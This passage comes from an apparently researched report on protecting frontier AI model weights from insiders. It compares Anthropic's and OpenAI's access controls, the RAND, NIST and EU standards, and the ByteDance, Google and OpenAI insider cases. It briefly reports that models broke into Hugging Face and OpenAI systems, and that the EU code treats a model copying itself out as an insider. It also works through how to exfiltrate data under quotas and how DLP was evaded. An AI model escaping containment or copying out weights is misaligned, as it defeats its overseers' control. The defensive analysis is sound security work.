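The wording led to a public argument about whether Anthropic was following its own policy. In an online discussion, a critic pointed out that Claude runs in Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres, on machines that hold copies of the weights. All three companies have reasons to want a competitor's model. The critic argued that their staff could access those machines with an executive's support, even though Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams.

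One Anthropic employee replied that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys its models, including cloud providers, and that it had made no exceptions. A second said the threat was out of scope because a 14 May 2025 update had excluded sophisticated insiders. The critic objected that hardly anyone would read "insider" to include another company's staff. The second employee said he had taken the term to mean people with authorized access to the weights. Even after asking colleagues, he didn't know why the policy referred to systems that process the weights.

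If the definition of a sophisticated insider depends on access to the systems, it includes a cloud engineer who can log in to the right machine, and Anthropic promised nothing about her. If it depends on authorization, she is in scope and Anthropic has to be able to stop her. The employee believed that it could, but said that the judgement wasn't his to make and that he didn't know all the details. He also said that he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

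Another participant pointed to Amazon's server hardware, which is designed so that Amazon's own staff have no way to read customers' data. An outside security firm had reviewed it. The critic thought a competent team with unlimited physical access to a server would probably still manage to read the data. Nobody outside the companies can settle that from published documents. The critic does seem right that the text, read carefully, does not exclude the people who run a supplier's data centre.

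When a cloud provider's employee accesses a machine that holds model weights, the provider is the first to log it. Anthropic requires its partners to keep audit logs and to control who may approve access for model deployments, but it has to rely on those logs being complete.

### OpenAI's AccessManager

OpenAI described its system a year earlier, in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024). Its researchers work on Microsoft Azure clusters that OpenAI manages with Kubernetes, and an in-house service, AccessManager, decides who gets which permission. Each resource has a strict or flexible policy that names the approvers. More than one person has to approve access to storage that contains model weights. Permissions to sensitive resources lapse after a set time unless the holder renews them.

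AccessManager also used GPT-4, which was OpenAI's main model at the time, to help people request narrower access. Cloud systems tend to accumulate broad roles because engineers in a hurry request roles they know will work. In AccessManager, an engineer searches for the resource she needs, and the model suggests roles that grant access to it. If the researcher searched for m1, a good suggestion would be a role that can read only that model, and a poor one would be a role that can write to all research storage.

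The requester checks the role the model suggests, and approvers check it again if the role's policy requires approval. Otherwise, only the requester checks it, and they have little reason to object that a role is too broad. Using a model therefore seems safest for the weights themselves, where approvers always see the result, and riskier for the many lesser permissions that an intruder could combine.

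The network let researchers' jobs send data only to destinations on a list. Such a list complements Anthropic's bandwidth limit, since the list blocks transfers to unknown hosts at any speed, while the limit slows transfers through permitted ones. OpenAI withheld details of how it detects theft.

AccessManager does not end standing access, for two reasons. OpenAI did not say how long a permission lasts, and someone who can easily renew one every few days has permanent access in practice. OpenAI also applied expiry to *sensitive* resources without defining which resources were sensitive, and according to former employees, the company's code did not count.

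### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, partly through vulnerabilities in shared services. The changes that followed mainly aim to contain models, but some also affect engineers.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) lists fewer standing privileges, the removal of potentially vulnerable shared services, and better collection and monitoring of security logs. It doesn't specify whether the reduced privileges belonged to staff, to the service accounts that programs run under, or to both. Either way, OpenAI's research systems still had standing privileges two years after the company described AccessManager, and its security logging needed improvement.

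By November OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that frontier training should run without live internet access, and describes network barriers that cut off the entire cluster. OpenAI built these barriers against its models, but they would also block researchers. On such a cluster, the copy to an outside address in the running example would fail no matter who started it. An insider would have to use whatever route still carries code, results and weights between the cluster and the rest of the company, so the records of that route would be the most valuable.

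OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian and European rules for advanced AI. It lists the protections for unreleased weights: encryption, continuous monitoring, multi-factor authentication, approval by several people, and detailed logging. OpenAI limits the rate at which staff can access the weights through a software interface, and regularly reviews their access. The company also screens and trains employees and contractors, and watches for unusual activity.

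OpenAI's framework has no equivalent of Anthropic's footnote. It doesn't divide insiders into kinds or exclude any of them, but it also doesn't claim a testable level of protection against any of them. Anthropic's narrower promise exposed it to a charge of breaking its word, a risk that OpenAI avoids by describing its protections only in general terms. Still, the narrower promise is more useful to an outsider trying to judge how safe the weights are.

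| | Anthropic, 2025 | OpenAI, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | Physical security key | Multi-factor authentication |
| Stated reason | Required | Not mentioned |
| Approval | A second person, at the time of the request | Several people, under the policy for that resource |
| Expiry | Yes, length not given | Yes for sensitive resources, length not given |
| Outgoing data | Preliminary bandwidth limits | List of permitted destinations; later, frontier training cut off from the internet |
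| Exceptions | Exist; the company plans to reduce them | Allowed, with other controls to make up for them |

### What former employees told Reuters

Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a November 2026 story carried by NDTV, that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns with executives and the board since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Some staff came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. In 2023 a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", which he showed to board members after an outsider had broken in and taken details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the intruder saw only Slack channels open to the whole company.

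The complaints were mostly about information other than weights. Anyone who could open OpenAI's main code repository could read technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and in Slack. Three people also said that although employees often modified OpenAI's internal tools, including the sandboxes where researchers test new models, the company had not regularly reviewed the tools' security.

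OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in defences against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show the program is working. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls and now reviews its internal tools regularly.

The sources are anonymous and some may bear grudges, but OpenAI's publications support parts of their account. The July incident involved weaknesses in shared internal infrastructure, the kind of problem the three people described. OpenAI's August post confirms that standing privileges remained. The company has put considerable effort into catching up. One of Reuters' sources said that the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a security sprint involving more than 250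 people.

This shows that the company's most careful controls covered a small part of what a thief might want, but it doesn't show that the approval rules for weights failed.

### What a stolen account reached

In 2026, two security firms reported breaking into AI companies. The break-ins were close to a test of these controls because each began without legitimate access.

Hacktron took part in OpenAI's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find flaws. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*, Hacktron's researchers uploaded a malicious image as a profile picture to OpenAI's public discussion forum, which let them run their own code on the forum's server. They then used a flaw in OpenAI's single sign-on, which lets one login open many services, to take over employees' ChatGPT accounts without passing the usual login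 screens. After they reported the flaws, OpenAI fixed them within 14 hours, and the researchers received $6,500.

One of the accounts belonged to an employee who had connected Codex to the company's code. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, reports that this gave Hacktron access to the main repository less than 72 hours after it found the first bug. The researchers opened one harmless pull request (a proposed code change) and stopped without reading the source. They said they could in theory have reached Slack and email too, since people connect such services to ChatGPT and Codex.

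Hacktron didn't try to reach the weights, so the episode is not direct evidence about AccessManager, but it is an example of access outside that system. The employee had connected the agent to the code some time before, and the connection kept working for whoever controlled the account. That is standing access, although no administrator would have listed it as a privileged account. An approval requiring a physical key would probably have stopped Hacktron, whose method got around the login but didn't give them the key.

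A pull request is another way to reach the weights. Jobs that load weights run code from the company's repositories, so a malicious change that reaches such a job can read the weights with the job's own permissions, without anyone filing an access request. An access log for the weights would not reveal this kind of theft, because the reads would look like those of an ordinary evaluation. The defence is again a second person, who reviews the change. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that several people must approve a change to its infrastructure code before it goes into use. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to sensitive repositories and uses Claude to help review routine ones.

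In the second case, Cathedral Systems claimed in late October 2026 that it had entered Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. As NDTV reported, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the data accessed included some business contacts and a set of basic user account records. That reply doesn't directly address the Slack claim, and Cathedral's chief executive didn't answer Reuters' questions. A few days later, OpenAI announced that Cathedral would help test its defences. Cathedral gains from publicity, but OpenAI evidently considers it competent.

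In these cases and the 2023 break-in at OpenAI, outsiders reached chat and code, which many employees can open at any time, but no one has reported that they reached weights. Approval rules may be part of the reason. However, two of the three intruders were firms with a reputation to protect, and at least Hacktron stopped on purpose.

### What approval costs

Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI as a researcher in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while the competition is so intense. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its stricter standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The delays it described came from pausing jobs that run code or use the internet, then moving each to a better isolated environment, so they are weak evidence of how long a researcher waits for a colleague's approval. Anthropic said its extra code reviews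 did not significantly slow its engineers, but gave no measurements.

The time spent on approvals depends on how often researchers need them. As a rough estimate, suppose that 60 researchers each need access to weights once a day, and that an approver answers after 15 minutes and spends three minutes on each request. In total, approvers would spend three hours a day on requests and researchers would wait 15 hours, though most could do something else meanwhile. That is manageable for a company. Requiring approval for every job would be unreasonable, because a researcher with a two-minute job, the median length in the Shanghai clusters, would wait about seven times as long as the job ran.

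Companies can avoid much of this by giving fewer people a reason to open the files. Most researchers who evaluate a model need only its answers or scores. An evaluation service with permission to read the weights could take the name of a model and a benchmark and return the results. The rate-limited interfaces in OpenAI's framework may serve a similar purpose. Requests for the files would then be rare enough for an approver to consider each one carefully. However, the service has standing access to every model, and so does anyone who can change its code. Reviews of that code therefore have to be as strict as the approvals they replace.

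### Emergencies and exceptions

Both companies acknowledge exceptions. OpenAI considered them vital in some cases, provided that other controls compensate. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps, so some existed on the day the rule took effect.

The usual argument for an exception to two-party control is a failure at night, when a training run stops at three in the morning, the latest checkpoint is damaged, and only one engineer is awake. Many companies keep an emergency account for such cases, which gives access immediately and alerts a reviewer. The account lets one person open the weights alone, which two-party control prevents. If the reviewer doesn't read the alert until nine, the 33-minute copy in the running example will have finished hours earlier. An insider can also wait for an emergency, or cause one by stopping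 a job.

Waiting for a second engineer is less expensive than it sounds. If a run uses 10,000 GPUs at an assumed two dollars an hour each, a half-hour wait wastes $10,000. A company that spends billions on training can pay a second person to be on call. Automatic restarts from the last good checkpoint would prevent most of these waits, because no one would have to open the file.

It is harder to handle a failure of the approval system itself, for instance if an attacker has taken it over, because someone then needs a way in that doesn't depend on it. A company can still require two people, for example by splitting the emergency credentials between them. The bandwidth limits should stay in force during the emergency, since repairing a training run doesn't require sending weights out of the building. Reporting the number of emergency uses to someone outside the engineering teams would show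 whether emergency access was becoming routine.

### Do approvers refuse?

None of the documents from Anthropic or OpenAI gives the share of requests that approvers reject, and the number would be hard to interpret even if they did. A low share could mean that approvers accept everything without checking, as in Teleport's sample session, or equally that honest staff ask only for what they need because they know a colleague will look.

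A company can find out which by testing its approvers, as many already test employees with fake phishing emails. Security staff would file flawed requests, such as ones with a reason that doesn't match the model requested, a role broader than the task needs, or a requester who recently left the project. The share that approvers catch measures their attention directly, and a company could publish that figure without helping a thief much.

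Such a test measures protection against stolen accounts and careless requests, but not against a researcher who has a legitimate reason for access. She might need m1 for a benchmark, get a colleague's justified approval, and then use the same permission an hour later to make a second, unauthorized copy.

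## What outside standards ask for: RAND, NIST and the EU code of practice

The researcher in the running example can make a second copy of the weights because her account is allowed to read the weight files. RAND (2024), a US research institute, recommended that companies facing insider threats remove this permission from everyone. Its report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials. The recommendations are not binding. NIST publishes a catalogue of security controls that is mandatory for US federal agencies but optional for AI companies. The European Union's code of practice is also voluntary, but it is backed by an enforceable law.

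### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines its security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers a system can probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Despite the similar name, SL3 is separate from Anthropic's ASL-3.

| Level | Attackers | Copies of the weights | People with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted | Relevant groups of employees |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | On servers only, never on laptops; researchers may copy them to other servers under the same rules | The whole development team, with hardware security keys |
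| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | In a few central locations; researchers cannot add one | 100 with limited output, 50 on an isolated network, 20 who can make copies |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | In physically separate setups | As SL3, but no one person or pair can enter a setup without further approval |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | On an isolated network, or in special hardware that cannot release them | Nobody works alone |

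At SL1 the company logs which account accessed the weights and when. At SL2 it records every direct access to the weights, and every change to code that can access them, in a system that accepts new entries but no edits. RAND doesn't name a tool, so a company could use kernel logs, a gateway's recordings or both. SL2 would allow the researcher's `rsync` command if `eval2` met the same rules. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at this level, but SL2 isn't designed to stop them.

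#### What changes at SL3

At SL3 even authorized users lose direct read access, because it "enables trivial copying". RAND offers three alternatives:

- **Reviewed functions.** The security team approves a few services that are hard to abuse. For an evaluation, the researcher would send text to the model and get text back.
- **Limited output.** She may run any code next to the weights, on a server that can send out only a small amount of data.
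- **An isolated room.** She may work with the weights freely on machines that have no outside connection, and guards keep storage devices from entering or leaving.

Each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. The researcher's `rsync` command would fail because her account couldn't open the files. Reviewers would no longer have to tell her routine copies from theft, because any attempt to read the files directly would be suspicious. The restriction mainly burdens researchers who study how models work internally. RAND acknowledges that popular debugging and interpretability software needs full access to the weights and doesn't fit any of the three alternatives.

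The second alternative depends on the size of the limit. RAND suggests that a server send out less than 1% of the size of the weights per year, and gives 400 KB per hour as an example. It also suggests a quota of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher, with at most 50 accounts. A thief may need only 4 bits of each weight, because models still work fairly well at that precision. For the 2 TB model in the running example, that is 500 GB. One researcher using her whole quota for theft would need about 42 years. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need ten months, sending out data at a rate of 30% of the model's full size per year. The personal quota is therefore a good defence against a single insider, but only the limit on the whole server stops the intruder.

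SL3 also ends standing access, though RAND doesn't state how often people must renew their permissions. Staff check samples of the traffic to and from the weights, while software looks for sudden increases in volume and unusually long connections. The company tells employees about this monitoring as a deterrent.

RAND's insider programme at SL3 includes background checks for all employees, and screening every six months for those who can access the weights or other sensitive systems. Employees also learn how to report worrying behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of convicted employees who had taken data. In almost 40% of cases, people had noticed something concerning before the arrest. The study covers only people who were caught, so colleagues may notice warning signs less often in those who weren't.

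RAND also suggests a decoy, such as a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alert when someone opens it, but notes that many experts consider decoys ineffective. A decoy seems more likely to catch an intruder searching the network than a researcher who knows where the real files are.

#### SL4 and SL5

At SL4, hardware enforces the limits. Low-capacity cables keep a protected setup's total yearly output below, for example, 5% of the size of the weights. Logs travel over a one-way link to a separate network. Changes to the code that controls access to the weights wait at least 24 hours, which gives colleagues time to object. For people with direct access, RAND recommends a programme like the US military's for judging the reliability of staff who work with nuclear weapons.

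At SL5, no more than 50 GB may leave the isolated network each month. That would still allow 600 GB a year, which is more than a 4-bit copy of the 2 TB model. The protection therefore depends on SL4's lower limit and on the people who must approve each removal. RAND wrote in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless access was limited to the low tens of people, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed about output limits, which some found highly useful and others found ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. RAND's figures are therefore better used as starting points than as thresholds.

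### Later proposals for the highest level

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, proposes a national effort to reach SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of detailed requirements by members of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Security leaders from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, though the draft notes that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

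The draft puts a company's model development on a network with no outside connections. "Weight enclaves" on that network contain the systems that need direct access to the weights, including those for training, fine-tuning and running the model. Each enclave sits in a single facility, runs only tested and signed code, and has a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth. Transfers that exceed the limit have to go on encrypted physical media. If the researcher's two clusters were separate enclaves, the 2 TB would probably move on a drive. The record of who approved, carried and received the drive would then matter more than a terminal recording.

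Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five sensitivity levels. Vetting ranges from basic checks to interviews with the employee and their references, and monitoring increases with each level. Only people at the top level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and even they work in pairs. Two people must authorize critical operations on the most sensitive models. The task force doubts that private companies can vet people well enough without government help, and lists this as an open question.

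The draft also describes a problem with approving actions one at a time. Someone could combine several permitted operations to extract data, and current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this. A reviewer reading a log that labels each operation as authorized would also miss the extraction unless they looked at the sequence.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to the methods behind a model. A person can pass on some of these methods in a short conversation or learn them by looking at a screen, so limits on outgoing data do little to protect them. The main defence is to divide knowledge into compartments, which starts formally at the third level. Session recordings can reveal one compartment's knowledge to reviewers outside it, so a company that uses compartments should apply them to its recordings and reviewers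 too.

### NIST's controls

The SL5 draft is an overlay, a set of additions and changes, on NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. NIST assigns many of these controls to low, moderate and high baselines, according to how much harm a breach would cause. An organisation can add controls that are in no baseline. These are the ones closest to the subject of recording and access:

| Control | What the organisation must do | Baselines |
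|---|---|---|
| AU-2, event logging | Choose which events to log and justify the choice | All |
| AC-6(9), privileged functions | Log their use | Moderate and high |
| AU-9, protection of audit information | Protect logs and logging tools from unauthorized access, change and deletion | All |
| AU-9(2), separate storage | Keep logs on a physically different system | High |
| AU-14, session audit | Be able to record or watch user sessions in circumstances it defines, in consultation with lawyers | None |
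| AC-3(2), dual authorization | Require two people's approval for commands or actions it selects | None |
| SC-7(10), exfiltration | Prevent it, and test the defences | None |
| PM-12, insider threat program | Run one, with an incident team from several disciplines | Organisation-wide |

A company could therefore meet even the high baseline without recording any terminal sessions or requiring a second person to approve access to weights. Sudo's logs don't fill this gap, and neither does logging privileged functions unless the company defines reading weights as a privileged function.

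NIST's event logging control covers an engineer working on the cluster. According to STIGViewer's *Event Logging*, which reproduces the control, an organisation must explain why the events it has chosen to log are adequate to support investigations after an incident, and must review that choice. A company that stores model weights on a cluster would find it hard to justify logging only logins, because login records wouldn't show which files a user had opened.

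#### Compute nodes

NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay*, SP 800-234, adapts the catalogue to large clusters. The final version (Guo et al.) starts from the moderate baseline and tailors 60 controls, with an emphasis on performance. That baseline includes neither session audit nor dual authorization, so an AI company would have to check that its own version has them.

In a talk on NIST's earlier guide, Guo (2024), in *NIST HPC Security Working Group*, explained that clusters need their own guidance because they run different applications for different missions, and their data may have its own security requirements. Companies that guard model weights may also need their own guidance, and the draft overlay's low priority for logging on compute nodes suits them poorly. The 17 people who wrote the overlay work for government agencies, national laboratories, universities and similar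 bodies, and none lists an AI company as an employer.

Such a company can keep NIST's order of priority and still load the short list of GPU-node audit rules on every compute node. It could then use the event-logging control to justify leaving out the other rules.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't define "adequate". The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives companies one way to show that they comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary but says it may indicate what regulators elsewhere will expect.

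A company that signs the chapter must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to withstand. The appropriate measures depend on that goal, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation for responsible AI. The code lists measures, but a signatory may replace one with an alternative that achieves the same objective.

For unreleased weights, the list includes a register of every device and location that stores them, monitoring of access to those devices, and alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage. In the running example, the alert would help if `eval2` pointed to an outside machine and the company checked the network address against its register. It would not catch a copy to a managed machine from which the researcher could later take the data. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, adds that the requirement doesn't apply to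 a model less capable than some openly available one, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the Security Goal in the EU code of practice must cover insiders. Companies must run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, read or write access to unreleased weights or the systems that manage them. They must also train people to recognise and report insider threats. Sandboxes are required too, because the code also counts a model that tries to copy itself out as an insider.

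The background checks apply to the people Anthropic's 2025 policy called sophisticated insiders and left out of its security claim. But requiring a background check is much weaker than requiring a promise to stop them, because an employee with a clean record can decide to steal after passing it.

In August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require changes, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

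The Commission enforces the Act rather than the code, so it can't fine a company simply for omitting a measure on the code's list. It would have to judge whether the company's protection was adequate. Meta and other companies that didn't sign the code have to show that their protection is adequate in some other way. After a theft, detailed access records would help a company defend itself, so it has a reason to keep them even though neither the Act nor the code requires session recording.

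The table compares the three documents. "Outcome only" marks a goal for which the document names no method.

| Requirement | RAND | NIST SP 800-53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log access to weights | Account and time from SL1; all direct access from SL2 | Events the organisation chooses and justifies (outcome only) | Monitoring of devices that store weights (outcome only); alerts on copies to unmanaged devices |
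| Record sessions | Reviewable records of direct access from SL2 (outcome only) | Session audit, in no baseline | Not named |
| Protect the records | No edits from SL2; one-way link from SL4 | Protection in all baselines (outcome only); separate system in the high one | Not named |
| Approval by a second person | Several people for each full copy from SL3 | Dual authorization, in no baseline | Not named |
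| Limit the number of people | 100, 50 and 20 at SL3 | Only those who need access (outcome only) | Only those who need access (outcome only) |
| Limit outgoing data | 1% of the weights per year for some interfaces at SL3; 5% for a whole setup at SL4 | Prevent exfiltration, in no baseline (outcome only) | Interfaces that are hard to abuse, for example through output limits |
| Guard against insiders | Screening every six months from SL3; reliability programme from SL4 | Insider threat program with an incident team | Background checks and training |

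## What records showed in three insider cases: ByteDance, Google and OpenAI

The standards are based on the assumption that screening, output limits and good logs will stop or expose insiders. Three cases partly test this assumption. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with colleagues' training work. A Google engineer copied confidential documents in 2022 and 2023. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in a conference room.

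Nobody has reported that any of the three took model weights. The claims against them differ in legal standing. A Chinese court ruled against the intern, and a US jury convicted the Google engineer, who is appealing. The OpenAI engineer faces only allegations and is presumed innocent.

### ByteDance: an intern and his colleagues' training runs

Tian Keyu, a postgraduate student at Peking University, had been an intern at ByteDance for three years when the company dismissed him in August 2024. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company claims that he tampered with the code of a model training project in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. ByteDance said the interference affected one research project but not its official projects or the rest of its business. It sued him in a Beijing court, asking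 for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology.

The amount of damage is disputed. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) put it at $10 million. NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore* reports that ByteDance called rumours in China of losses in the millions of dollars and more than 8,000 GPUs "seriously exaggerated". ByteDance had a reason to play down the damage in public but to claim all of it in court, so the 8 million yuan it sued for is probably closer to an upper limit than the $10 million.

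The court awarded much less. IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, a Chinese summary of an October 2026 Bloomberg report, states that the court found Tian in breach of contract, ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and took away all his wages. 聯合新聞網's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元* reports the same outcome. Tian told Bloomberg he had shut down a program another intern was running to free computing power for other researchers. He admitted this was wrong and described it as tit for tat.

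ByteDance describes changes to code, while Tian describes stopping a program. A breach of contract could cover either, and each would leave a different trace. On a cluster that uses Slurm, it would look like this:

- **Cancelling a job.** Slurm's accounting shows the user number of whoever cancelled it. Ordinary users can cancel only their own jobs, so Tian would have needed a shared account or extra rights.
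- **Stopping a process on the compute node.** The usual command, `kill`, is built into the shell and starts no program, so command auditing misses it. An audit rule for the `kill` system call would record the sender's login ID and the process that received the signal.
- **Changing shared code.** To record this, an operator needs an audit rule for writes to the code. Otherwise the only trace may be a colleague's job that fails, under the colleague's name.

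ByteDance has not disclosed what alerted it to the alleged sabotage or which records led it to Tian. It dismissed him no more than three months after the first alleged act. Sabotage is easier to notice than theft because colleagues see their runs fail, whereas copying weights leaves the originals in place.

Time-limited access would have changed little, because an intern who trains models needs the cluster every day. Separate accounts and a second person's review of changes to shared code would have done more. Time limits would have helped in another Beijing case from 2024, which Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes. An engineer's old password still worked about a month after his department had to move off a cluster. He deleted 89 TB of another department's data before maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later.

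### Google: a year of uploads

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres, in particular the part that makes GPUs work efficiently. The fullest account of his case is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). Its contents are allegations, and although a jury later convicted Ding of the thefts, it didn't have to decide every detail of how Google's monitoring worked.

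According to the prosecutors, Ding's job gave him authorized access to confidential information about the data centres' hardware, software and AI models. Between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files from Google's network to a personal account on Google's cloud service. The files described Google's AI chips, its GPU systems, its network cards and the software that assigns work to thousands of chips. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) gave the number of files as more than 500. The known number roughly doubled over the next eleven months, probably because investigators examined more of the account. At trial, prosecutors presented more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty*.

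#### What Google logged, and what it flagged

Google logged employees' activity on its network, including file transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. It also kept a database of badge scans, the network addresses of logins and records of two-factor authentication. Automated tools and analysts checked this database for signs of malicious activity. If an employee's account logged in from one place while her badge opened a door in another, the security team received an alert.

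Google also had data-loss prevention, software that checks for confidential material leaving a company's network. Such software commonly searches for known files, labels or passages of text. Ding changed the form of the documents on his company laptop before uploading them, so the uploaded files differed from the ones Google had stored. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* reports the Justice Department's allegation that this evaded the software. Google's activity history still recorded the uploads, but for more than a year no alert led anyone to read those entries.

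The end came quickly, as the indictment's dates show:

| Date | What happened | How Google learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2023 | While in China, Ding uploads more files to a second personal account | Google detects the upload by 8 December |
| 8 December | He tells an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and signs a statement that he has deleted all copies | Interview |
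| 14 December | He books a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January | Google doesn't know at the time |
| 26 December | He resigns | Email to his manager |
| 29 December | Google searches his network history and finds the uploads of 2022 and 2023 | It has learned that he presented himself at a Beijing investor conference as the head of his own startup |

Google's monitoring detected one upload, made seven months after the main series had ended. Prosecutors don't explain how Google detected it. Google interviewed Ding and had him sign a statement, which was false. It searched the older logs 21 days later. When the FBI searched Ding's accounts on 13 January 2024, it found more than 1,000 confidential files in the account he had used since 2022.

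Google began its search after learning about the startup from outside its own systems. An ordinary activity log was then enough to reconstruct a year of uploads. The first upload was 19 months old by that time, so under a one-year retention period Google would have lost the entries for the first seven months.

The badge records wrongly showed Ding at his American office on 4, 6 and 8 December, while he was in China. Google's investigators watched footage from the building's entrance and saw another employee scanning his badge. The employee said Ding had asked for this. A badge log identifies only the card, just as a login ID identifies only the account, so the investigators needed the footage to see who had used the badge.

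#### Verdict and sentence

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing secrets to benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August. He ruled that no reasonable jury could have been sure that Ding knew or intended, during the uploads, that they would benefit the Chinese government.

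That ruling shows a limit of the technical evidence. Google's logs could show what Ding uploaded and when, but prosecutors relied on slides, applications and company memos as evidence of his purpose. Much of that material dated from late 2023, after the main uploads had stopped.

On 1 September, Judge Vince Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for the thefts. Sentencing guidelines suggested zero to six months. Chhabria called the thefts a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the sentence also includes two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. In October, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that Ding was appealing and that the State Department had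 sanctioned his business network.

#### What other controls would have changed

A terminal recording would not have shown the copying, because Ding copied documents on a laptop and didn't need a shell. A bandwidth limit like Anthropic's would not have helped either, because documents are too small to trigger it.

Requiring approval for time-limited access might have done more. Ding worked on software for GPUs, but the stolen files included detailed designs of Google's own chips, the TPUs. An approver could have asked why he needed them, and investigators could have compared his written reason with the uploads. But his work involved the whole data centre, so an approver might well have accepted the request.

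Narrower access would also have helped Google in court. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers argued many of the documents were open to a wide range of employees and contractors. Prosecutors said Google restricted the trade secrets to staff who needed them for their work, and the jury rejected the defence. A list of approved access requests would have made that argument easier to settle.

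### OpenAI: a recorder behind a television

OpenAI hired Abdulrahman Alfozan as an engineer in July 2025. Prosecutors allege that he hid a thumb-sized recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, behind the television of a San Francisco conference room that executives used for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. He is charged with illegally intercepting spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026), he had no authority to enter the room, and only executives and their assistants could book it, though a booking restriction alone does not physically prevent entry.

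OpenAI's security staff found the recorder during a sweep of the room on 30 September 2026, two days after the alleged installation, according to a BBC story relayed in RMF24's *Podsłuch w sercu OpenAI*. The room had no camera then, but the company had installed one by early October. On 5 October, prosecutors say, the camera filmed Alfozan looking behind the television, and staff found a similar recorder in an unattended bag that also held his wallet and identification. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

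Alfozan's lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character" and pointed out that prosecutors charged his client under a recording law, not as a foreign agent. Prosecutors also mention one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia, which Pernik said his client had booked beforehand.

#### The logged questions

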